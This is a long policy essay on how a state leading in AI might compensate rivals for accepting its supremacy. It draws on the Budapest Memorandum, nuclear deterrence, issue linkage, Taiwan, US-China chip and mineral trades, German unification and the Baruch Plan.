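When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen heavy bombers on its territory. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have taken control of the weapons, but it would then have had to maintain them with a collapsing economy and against the wishes of both Russia and the United States.

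In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling. Over the first ten months, Russia would provide 100 tonnes of reactor fuel and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States gave financial help. Each side could see the other deliver, and the last warheads left in 1996.

Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994 it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. The three nuclear powers made six commitments:

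- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows
- not to use economic coercion to make it serve their own interests
- to seek immediate action by the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state
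- to consult if questions arose about these commitments

In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because they thought "guarantees" would imply a military commitment like the one to NATO members. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees". The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and Russia could veto action by the Security Council.

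In February 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president from office, Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea. Russia annexed it in March and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Vladimir Putin suggested that the change of government amounted to a revolution that had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris, but Russia's did not join them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and Western governments imposed sanctions.

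President Zelensky asked for consultations again on 19 February 2022. Russia began its full-scale invasion five days later and vetoed another Security Council resolution the day after that. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not fight, which was consistent with the agreement they had signed.

Russia delivered the fuel because Ukraine still had warheads to withhold. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to last long after the warheads were gone, and Russia broke it once it was stronger and wanted something the promise ruled out. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would reliably hold Russia back. Nobody knows whether a deterrent would have worked, or whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons without provoking an earlier war. But a state that gave up its AI programme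 for a promise of safety would be taking a similar risk, and it might find the programme even harder to rebuild than a nuclear arsenal.

### Leaving the rival's nuclear weapons alone

A rival whose nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack already has a guarantee against invasion that doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides had an assured ability to retaliate. The leader only has to leave the rival's ability to retaliate intact.

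In theory, AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding and destroying the weapons, shooting down the missiles, or hacking the systems that control them. Fearon thinks that a competent nuclear state could counter all three. It could add decoys, keep weapons moving and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, it could put missile submarines in lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China. A successful hack would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again.

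Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of stopping them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To have a 50% chance, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.8% per warhead. The danger to the rival is a failure that affects every weapon at once, such as a hacked command system, because the chances are then no longer independent and a large arsenal gives much less protection.

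If a rival believed that AI could disarm it, the guarantee would become a reason to act early, while its weapons still worked. The rival might also build more warheads, or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely. Fearon considers a planned first strike improbable and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

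The leader could promise not to develop the means to disarm its rival, but the rival would again have to trust the leader. The ABM Treaty was such a promise, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had become much weaker. The withdrawal was legal because the treaty let either side leave with six months' notice. Fearon notes that the withdrawal appears to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that missile defences can't stop, including Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia stayed safe from a disarming strike because it could replace the promise with weapons of its own.

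Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and where governments have them, they do little to protect against AI-assisted propaganda that turns a government's own people against it. The Chinese Communist Party may fear such propaganda more than invasion.

### How much confidence a guarantee needs

The argument for guarantees is that they can make a deal possible when money can't. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival that expected the leader's supremacy to end its regime put its stake at 400. It wanted at least 145 to accept, and the leader would pay no more than 55. Suppose a guarantee the rival fully believed would lower its stake to 150. The least it would accept then falls to 0.4 × 150 − 15 = 45, and the two sides can agree. A leader with no wish to attack can therefore reduce the minimum payment by 100 by giving up an option it didn't want to use.

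But the rival has to be very confident that the guarantee will hold. If it sees only an even chance of that, its stake is 275 and it wants 95, which is still too much. A deal becomes possible only when its confidence reaches 90%. If the guarantee must last 30 years, the chance of a breach can't be more than about 0.35% a year. By comparison, the promise to respect Ukraine's borders lasted just over 19 years.

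A leader that wants to remove its rivals for good will be strongly tempted to break a security guarantee, because an overthrown government can't punish the betrayal. A rival cheated of its promised income, by contrast, can still rearm or look for allies.

A rival with a working nuclear deterrent needs much less trust in the leader's promise. If the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that its weapons will go on protecting it, the promise matters only in the other 20% of cases. Even odds that the leader would keep its word in those cases would raise the rival's overall confidence to 90%. A state without nuclear weapons would need to be 90% confident in the promise itself.

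## Territory, political concessions and links to other disputes

Security guarantees and shares of AI wealth both depend on how the leader behaves after it has gained supremacy. A leader could instead give its rival territory, a political concession or a win in another dispute straight away, while the rival can still retaliate. If the leader picks something that matters more to the rival than to itself, it also gives up less than it would by paying cash.

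### How linking two disputes creates a bargain

Suppose that the leader and the rival both want the AI lead and a group of islands, and that neither prize can be divided. Each side has an even chance of winning a fight over either one, and each fight costs each side 5. (These figures, like the others in the examples below, are invented.)

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI lead | 80 | 40 |
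| Value of the islands | 20 | 60 |
| Expected result of fighting over both | 40 | 40 |
| Leader takes the AI lead, rival takes the islands | 80 | 60 |

If the leader and the rival treat the disputes separately, they will fight over both. The rival expects 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 from fighting over the AI lead, so it won't concede the lead for nothing. The leader expects 5 from fighting over the islands, so it won't concede those for nothing either. If they settle both disputes together, each gets what it cares about more and does better than it would by fighting.

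Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain such deals. They thought that in most of the well-known links of their time, a country that was dominant in one area, or had a veto there, was trying to get its way in others. But a link can also help both sides when a single agreement would give one country most of the gains and its domestic politics rule out paying the other in cash. An AI leader may well be in that position, because its voters would probably object less to lifting a sanction than to sending money to a rival.

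Linking AI to another dispute works only if the rival badly wants something else. A rival that feared for its regime and valued the AI lead at 400 would expect 195 from fighting over it, so an offer of islands worth 60 would not persuade it to give up the lead. Links therefore suit a rival that sees AI as one competition among several.

Adding an issue can also make agreement harder. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that it can create or enlarge the range of possible agreements, but can also shrink or destroy it. In the example, the leader could settle the AI dispute by paying the rival 20 in cash, without involving any other issue. If one side insisted on deciding the ownership of a holy city in the same deal, they could lose that agreement. Sebenius also warned that issues may be connected in unforeseen ways and that negotiators need more information. Carraro and Marchiori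 (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that this and another early work stressed the added burden of negotiating.

### Weakness, contagion and vetoes

A state that offers islands in return for acceptance of its AI lead may reveal that it fears sabotage more than it had admitted, and the rival may then ask for more. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that proposing to link two disputes can signal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise. States may therefore avoid proposing a link even when both would gain from it.

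Linking issues also means that a dispute over one can disrupt the others. A rival that accuses the leader of fortifying one of the islands may go back to sabotaging data centres. Suppose a deal has three parts, each with a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year, and any breakdown ends the whole deal. The deal then has a 27% chance of collapsing that year. But both sides may take more care over each part if they stand to lose all three.

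Linking issues also lets more people at home block a deal. President Nixon ran into this when he linked the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since 1945, to limits on Japanese textile exports. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, privately agreed in 1969, but the country's textile makers resisted and he couldn't deliver the limits for two years. The dispute nearly spoiled relations between the two allies. Nixon got the limits in October 1971, after threatening to impose quotas, and Okinawa returned to Japan the following May.

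### What states learn from bargaining over several issues

Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gives a reason to discuss several issues at once despite Morrow's warning. A state that admits it doesn't care much about one issue becomes more believable when it says it would fight over another. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they were not talking about Laos at that moment, to convince him that the United States would not give way on Berlin.

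In Trager's model, one state makes threats over two issues and the other decides what to concede. There is a 60% chance that the first state would go to war over any given issue. Its payoff is 50 if there is peace and it gets its way on both issues, and 20 if there is war. Losing an issue it doesn't care about lowers its payoff by 5.

If the two states can't communicate, the second usually concedes one issue and hopes that will be enough. It concedes both only 16% of the time. If they can communicate and the first state cares about only one issue, it has a good reason to say so, because the second will then concede that issue and the first will get a payoff of 45. Claiming to care about both would give the first state a 64% chance of getting everything and a 36% chance of war, for an average payoff of only about 39.

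Because such states tell the truth, a claim to care about both issues is also more convincing. When the second state hears that claim, it raises the chance it assigns to the first fighting for both from 36% to 69%, and it concedes both issues 33% of the time overall. On these figures, talking cuts the chance of war from about 50% to about 13%.

Trager and Morrow can both be right. A rival that concedes the race for commercial AI shows that it won't fight over commercial AI, so the leader will pay it less for conceding. But the leader should then take the rival's threat to fight over missile defence more seriously. This helps the two sides find a deal and agree on the size of the payment, though it gives the leader no extra reason to keep the deal once the leader is stronger.

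### Tests on alliances and trade talks

Until about fifteen years ago, the evidence that linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement came mostly from case studies of successful negotiations, which can't show how often linked offers fail. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combined new data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945 with an existing database of alliance treaties. It used matching to compare otherwise similar negotiations with and without an offer of economic cooperation in addition to military help. Such an offer raised the chance of an agreement by 36 percentage points.

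*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) examines whether states keep linked agreements, using alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have been recently. Poast chose them as a hard case because a buffer state is likely to be invaded, so its allies have a strong temptation to abandon it. He found that promises of trade cooperation made these alliances more credible.

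Both results are encouraging, but they come from states that already had a reason to work together. Allies usually share an enemy, so a trade offer only has to make a useful arrangement slightly better. Matching also adjusts only for differences the researcher can measure, so if governments mainly offered trade when talks were already going well, the true effect would be smaller than 36 points. In later work, Poast put more weight on whether the partners had compatible war plans and attractive alternatives to an alliance. A rival in an AI race has the obvious alternative of continuing to race.

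In a 2004 study, Christina Davis examined American talks with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Japan and the EU both protected their farmers heavily, but they opened their markets more when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link gave Japanese and European manufacturers, who wanted to export more, a reason to lobby against the farmers. Bringing in more domestic groups can thus help as well as hurt, if the new groups gain from the deal. Putting the link on the formal agenda also mattered, because it gave manufacturers good reason to believe that they would lose their own gains if the farm talks failed.

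A leader in AI could offer the rival's exporters better access to its market, which would give them a reason to argue for accepting the lead. But a general staff that expects to lose its deterrent will be much harder to outvote than farmers who lose a tariff, who can look for other work or live on subsidies.

### The Haldane mission of 1912

In 1912, two years before the First World War, Britain and Germany tried to link limits on their naval arms race to a political promise. Germany was building a battle fleet that alarmed the British, who depended on the sea for food and trade. That February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to find out whether Germany would build fewer ships and what it would want in return.

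Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war it had not started. Haldane could promise that Britain would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The two sides also discussed African colonies and a railway to Baghdad. Germany was about to pass a naval law that would add three battleships and keep more of its fleet ready for action. It would delay the ships but not give up the law. Neither side offered enough for an agreement, and the German parliament passed the law in May.

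Each side was asking the other for something that would change the balance of power. A neutral Britain might have allowed Germany to defeat France, leaving Britain to face a much stronger Germany alone. Germany could have resumed building warships at any time, while Britain could not have undone France's defeat. France, a third party, would also have borne most of the harm from a promise of neutrality.

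Britain also had little need to make concessions, because it was winning the naval race. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, promised to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme.

Britain and Germany made more progress on their smaller disputes once they stopped tying them to the German fleet. They initialled an agreement on Portugal's African colonies in 1913 and another on the Baghdad railway in June 1914. These agreements didn't prevent war that August. An AI leader could similarly settle several minor disputes with a rival without reducing the main danger.

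### Concessions that a leader can make early

Territory is the most obvious concession a leader can deliver before it gains supremacy. States have often sold territory, as when France sold Louisiana to the United States and Russia sold it Alaska. A leader could also accept a rival's sphere of influence and stop basing troops, selling arms or supporting friendly governments in a region the rival wants to dominate. It could recognise a border or government it had disputed, or give the rival more votes in an international institution.

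Recognition can be quick and hard to undo. In December 2020 the United States recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, and Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. President Biden took office a month later and did not reverse the decision. The people of Western Sahara, many of whom want independence, had no part in the bargain.

Giving a rival more votes in an international institution can take years. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund agreed on a reform that would raise China's share of the votes from about 4% to 6%, but the US Congress held it up until the end of 2015. The concession was small, and the United States kept its veto. A leader that wanted to compensate a rival with votes would need to start well before the power shift.

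Even a concession that the leader delivers at once is worth less to the rival if the leader can take it back later. Suppose a province brings the rival 3 a year, and the rival values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now. If the rival can keep the province for good, it is worth 30. If the rival expects the leader to retake it after three years, it is worth only 3 + 2.7 + 2.43, or about 8. The rival in the earlier bargaining example wanted at least 25 to accept the lead, so the province would be enough only if the rival could keep it for good.

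Retaking a province from a nuclear-armed rival is much riskier than stopping an annual payment. If the leading state hands over land instead of promising payments, it has to promise not to take the land back. The rival has a better chance of enforcing that promise if it cares enough about the land to run a serious risk for it.

### When the concession itself moves power

Land can also contain oil, a naval base or a mountain range that protects the capital. Fearon treats ceding such strategic territory as another commitment problem, because the state that receives it can use its stronger position to demand more. His example is the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland.

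In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for several islands in the Gulf of Finland, a lease on a naval base and a strip of land near Leningrad, which was only about 32 km from the border. As a side payment, it offered an area of Soviet Karelia about twice as large as the land it wanted. But the Karelian land was mostly forest, and the strip included part of Finland's main defences. The Finns feared that if they gave these up, they would face further demands and be less able to refuse them.

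Suppose that Finland was worth 100 to each side, that war would cost each side 10, and that the Soviet Union had a 50% chance of winning. Finland could then expect 40 from fighting. If giving up the strip raised the Soviet chance to 80%, the Soviet Union could expect 70 from a later war and would not settle for less, leaving Finland with at most 30. Even if the forest was worth another 5, Finland would do better to fight at once. The same holds for any concession that raises the other side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 20% of the prize here.

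Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. When they made peace in March 1940, Finland lost about a tenth of its territory, more than the Soviet Union had first asked for, but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer.

Fearon found in later work that war is less likely if such territory can change hands in small pieces. Each piece may be too small to fight over, so the weaker state gives up its position bit by bit without a war, though it may be no happier with the result.

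In an AI deal the roles would be reversed, with the stronger state giving territory to the weaker one. A concession that strengthens the rival then has an advantage, because it offsets part of the power shift and leaves the rival better able to punish a broken promise. The leader has to worry, though, that the rival might use a base or a supply of chips to demand more or to restart its own bid for supremacy.

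### Taiwan

China would probably ask for Taiwan first, and the island illustrates nearly all the problems with offering territory as a concession. China's government regards Taiwan as a breakaway province and says it will take it by force if necessary, although the People's Republic has never governed it. The United States doesn't recognise Taiwan as a country, but it is the island's main arms supplier, and US law requires it to help Taiwan defend itself. Taiwanese companies also make more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026).

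Taiwan isn't US territory, so the United States could only offer to stop helping it, for example by ending arms sales, declaring that it opposes Taiwanese independence or saying that it would not fight to defend the island. Each step would make it easier for China to pressure or invade Taiwan, but China would still have to persuade or defeat about 23 million people with their own army and elected government.

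People in Taiwan have the most at stake and would have no part in the negotiations. Surveys by National Chengchi University in Taipei have long found that most of them want to keep some version of the present arrangement, and that fewer than one in ten want unification, now or later. They would have good reason to doubt any promise that they could keep their way of life. China promised Hong Kong fifty years of autonomy from 1997, and in 2020 it imposed a security law that led to the arrest of most of the city's leading opposition politicians. A deal that prevented a war between two great powers could greatly benefit everyone, including people in Taiwan, who would be caught in the fighting. But that would not give Washington the right to trade away their freedom, and a deal they rejected might start the war it was meant to prevent.

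The chip factories make Taiwan strategic territory in Fearon's sense. If China captured them undamaged, it would control the source of the chips the American lead depends on. It probably couldn't keep the factories running at full capacity for long without machines, software and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, but it could deny their output to everyone else. If a war destroyed the factories, both countries would lose their supply, and the United States would at present lose more. An American government that gave up Taiwan in exchange for acceptance of its AI lead could therefore lose the lead as well.

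This could change as chip production moves to the United States. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, and Donald Trump has said he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to come to America. Taiwan is helping to pay for this move but has reason to worry about it, because the more chips the United States makes at home, the less it would lose by abandoning the island.

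Trump has already used American support for Taiwan in his bargaining with China. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, he said that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and that its approval depended on China. He called it "a very good negotiating chip". He didn't say exactly what he wanted in return, but he had been urging China to buy more American goods and help put pressure on Iran. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that this could lead to one of Taiwan's nightmares, in which other countries bargain over the island without including it in the negotiations.

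China bargained over the package too. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that China was believed to have threatened to cancel Xi Jinping's September summit in Washington if the United States approved the sale. The package was still on hold at the end of that month, and analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might wait because Xi and Trump were due to meet twice more that year.

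Beijing also wants the United States to say that it opposes Taiwan's independence, rather than that it "does not support" it, the usual American wording. China's official account of the September summit had Xi hoping that the United States would "adhere" to opposing independence, implying that it already did. Taiwan's foreign ministry said that this distorted the facts and that the island's sovereignty belongs to its people, as Associated Press' *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Chinese state media reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

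The United States could easily change its official wording on Taiwan or delay an arms sale to the island, but it could reverse either step fairly easily, so neither would persuade China to accept permanent inferiority in AI. Even if the sale later went ahead, Taiwan would have gone without the air-defence missiles in the meantime.

### Trading chips for minerals

The United States and China have linked AI chips to other disputes since at least 2024. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. When the Biden administration widened these restrictions in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from chips to military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US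 chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

In April 2025, during a tariff war with the Trump administration, China also began to require licences for exports of several rare earths. Car and electronics makers need these metals, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in America and Europe. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, describes these controls too as retaliation for the American chip restrictions.

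The first direct exchange came that summer. In April the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it said sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal under which China would export rare-earth magnets again. The H20 was much less capable than Nvidia's best chips, so the United States was giving up a small part of its advantage to keep its factories open.

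A much larger quarrel followed in the autumn, when China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. He and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and the White House published its terms two days later:

| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
| cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points | suspend its new rare-earth controls |
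| suspend for a year a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | suspend its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| suspend port fees on Chinese ships | buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year |
| | act against exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |

The truce didn't cover Nvidia's most advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump separately allowed sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, in return for a share of the revenue.

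By September 2026, China was meeting its soybean target but had fallen behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials said deliveries of rare earths were also falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The United States still extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. At the Washington summit, the two countries started a regular dialogue on AI but did not resolve their disputes over technology and Taiwan, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports.

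The chip dispute resumed on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote use of American chips. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must now identify their users, and companies need more licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rules could matter a lot, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

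China said the rules broke the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires. On the same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. In early December the truce still holds, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.

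These exchanges are good evidence that governments will bargain over AI even while describing it as a matter of national security, since both have traded chips for minerals and tariffs. The exchanges also suggest that problems in one part of a linked deal need not disrupt the rest. China could have let its suspension lapse in November without announcing anything new, but it extended it.

A bargain over supremacy would require much more than the chip exchanges, in which neither side has had to accept a permanent loss. The United States has sold China some of the means to catch up, whereas under such a bargain China would have to stop trying. The truce has also lasted because each side can still hurt the other. China can cut off minerals within days, and the United States can raise tariffs or withdraw licences just as fast. Neither has to trust the other for longer than a few months, and each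 can tolerate late deliveries because not much depends on them.

A state with AI supremacy might no longer fear a mineral embargo, because it could use AI to design substitutes and would be rich enough to build mines and refineries elsewhere. But it would still have to build them, which usually takes years, so China's hold on gallium could outlast its ability to sabotage American data centres. If the United States needed five years to replace Chinese supplies, China could punish a broken promise for about that long, unless the United States had built up a large stockpile first.

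## Past attempts to buy acceptance of a shift in power

Governments have offered compensation for a lasting loss of power, and in most cases the payments continued for about as long as the losing side could still withhold something the other side wanted. The truce between the United States and China does not require either side to accept such a loss.

### How often expected decline leads to war

Fearon's model predicts that a state will sometimes attack because it expects to weaken. This is hard to test because historical data record how strong states were, but not how strong their leaders expected them to become. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They found that the more a state's expected chance of winning a future war against another state rose, the more likely the other state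 was to start a war against it. However, a forecast from past data is only a proxy for what leaders believed, and it would probably miss a sudden breakthrough.

The effect may be small for ordinary shifts. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online statistics course, runs a simpler test on pairs of states that had a realistic chance of fighting between 1816 and 2010. Disputes involving military threats or force were more common in the year before a shift in power, but the difference was negligible in practice. The median year-to-year change in power was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few of the shifts resembled the large jump in Fearon's model.

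In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) studied bigger shifts in power, which states could see coming because a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. He found that preventive conflict was most likely when a very strong state faced a weak but rising one. In a poster on the same research, he put the chance of such a conflict at 16% for rivals about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, and 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq. A strong state loses less by attacking a weak one and can be more certain of the result, so a smaller shift is enough to make an attack worthwhile.

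Schub considers this good news for the United States and China, because two near-equals should fight only over a very large shift, but AI supremacy would be such a shift. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) also finds, in a theoretical model, that unlikely but extreme shifts are more dangerous than likely but moderate ones. In that model, war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts, because this leaves less money to compensate the declining state. Data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support the link between interest rates and war. An AI leader that borrowed to pay its rivals early would face the same constraint.

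None of these studies records whether anyone offered the declining state a deal, so they can't show how often compensation prevented a war. Individual cases show more clearly what happens to such offers.

### German unification, 1990

At the start of 1990 the Soviet Union had about 340,000 troops in East Germany, and legal rights there as one of the four victors of the Second World War. It was also losing its allies and running out of money. The United States and West Germany wanted a united Germany inside NATO, which would move the richest part of the Soviet bloc into the opposing alliance. They decided "to bribe the Soviets out", in the words of Robert Gates, then the U.S. deputy national security adviser, quoted in Sarotte's *Perpetuating U.S. Preeminence*.

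The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, reached a settlement with Gorbachev in the Caucasus that July. *Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks (July 17, 1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that Germany would stay in NATO and, in exchange, make deep cuts in its armed forces and give the Soviet Union considerable economic aid. The two German states and the four victors signed a treaty in Moscow on 12 September. It limited the united country's forces to 370,000, compared with nearly half a million in West Germany alone, and ruled out nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Soviet troops would leave the east by the end of 1994, and no other foreign troops or nuclear weapons would be stationed there.

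In the summer of 1990, before the treaty, West Germany guaranteed a bank loan of 5 billion marks to the Soviet Union. On 7 September Kohl offered 8 billion marks towards the cost of the withdrawal, but Gorbachev refused the offer. Three days later they agreed on 12 billion, most of it to build housing for the returning soldiers, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion. Those 15 billion marks were about 0.6% of West Germany's annual output.

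Gorbachev could probably have got more. He told Kohl in February that the two German states could reunite, before they had agreed on any payment. One of Kohl's advisers later told the broadcaster DW that if Gorbachev had asked for 50 or 80 billion marks at that moment, West Germany could hardly have said no. But Gorbachev's alternative to a deal was poor, since he would have had to keep an army in a country that wanted it gone and lose the loans his government needed.

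Both sides kept their promises. Germany paid while the troops were leaving, so Moscow could have halted the withdrawal if the money had stopped. The last Russian soldiers left on 31 August 1994, four months early, after Kohl had added 550 million marks to speed up the withdrawal. Germany has also kept its forces well below the agreed ceiling, though this was an easy promise to keep. Even the expansion planned in 2025 would take them only to about 260,000. The ban on foreign troops in the east has held too, although Russia complained in 2024 about a naval headquarters in Rostock. Germany replied that the headquarters was its own and that officers from allied countries only worked there.

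The two sides still disagree about what was promised on NATO expansion. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move an inch to the east. The treaty contains no such promise about any country except Germany. *Deal or No Deal?* (Shifrinson 2016) concludes from archives that American officials gave the Soviets informal assurances against expansion while keeping the option open for themselves. A contribution to *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (2024) calls the Russian claim of a broken promise false. It says declassified Soviet documents confirm that Gorbachev and his foreign minister took Baker's phrase to refer only to East German territory.

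Historians disagree about what Baker meant, but nobody has produced a written commitment. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including three former Soviet republics. By then Russia had no army in Germany to bargain with. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was consistent with a declining state's fear of a shifting military balance. If so, the payments of 1990 bought a peaceful withdrawal but not Russia's permanent acceptance of the new balance. Others put more weight on Vladimir Putin's belief that Ukraine is not a real nation, which no payment to Gorbachev could have changed.

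### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

Britain accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere for very little in return. Campbell (2009), in *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903*, counts at least three important clashes between the two countries there, all of which the United States won:

- In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and hinted at war. Britain agreed. The arbitrators gave it about 90% of the disputed land in 1899, but it had conceded the right of the United States to interfere.
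- A treaty of 1850 barred both countries from controlling a canal across Central America alone. Britain gave up this right in the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, and the United States built the Panama Canal.
- In 1903 a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge settled the border between Alaska and Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt had let the British know that he might otherwise draw the line by force. The English judge voted with the Americans on the main points.

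Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote privately in 1902 that Britain might have reduced the United States to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War, and that a country does not get two such chances. By then a preventive war would have been hopeless, because Canada was nearly impossible to defend and Britain was fighting in South Africa and worried about Germany, France and Russia. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* describes Britain as overextended and weaker than the United States in the region. In Fearon's model, a state in this position expects to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it gives way without payment.

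Britain benefited by being able to bring warships home to face Germany, and it had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada by 1906. It also earned goodwill by quietly siding with the United States in the 1898 war against Spain. History Today's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain* credits this support with a lasting effect on Roosevelt. Canada, which had the most to lose over Alaska, received none of these benefits directly.

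The only specific promise Britain received was that the Panama Canal would charge ships of all nations the same tolls. In 1912, two years before the canal opened, the US Congress exempted American ships sailing between American ports. Britain protested but could not compel a change. President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in June 1914, arguing that the country's good name was worth more than the tolls. He also wanted British support for his policy in Mexico. The stronger state therefore returned to a promise that nobody could enforce, but keeping it required little sacrifice and Britain was still useful.

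Britain could afford to be relaxed because the United States had no means of invading the British Isles and no apparent wish to.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, which would also share the peaceful uses of the technology. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. Under this plan, the Soviet Union would give up its attempt to build a bomb, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

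The two countries disagreed about who should go first. According to an account by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States was to hand over its know-how, then its nuclear plants, then its uranium and plutonium, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. The whole process could have taken years. The authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, so foreign inspectors would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up a single bomb. They would have seen much of what Stalin most wanted to hide, including how weak the country was after the war.

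In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch argued that each stage would build the confidence needed for the next, but he gave no dates for the stages. He also added penalties that Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left out. According to a US Energy Department history on its OSTI website, he wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union expected the United States to have a majority on the Council, so it saw the veto as its only protection.

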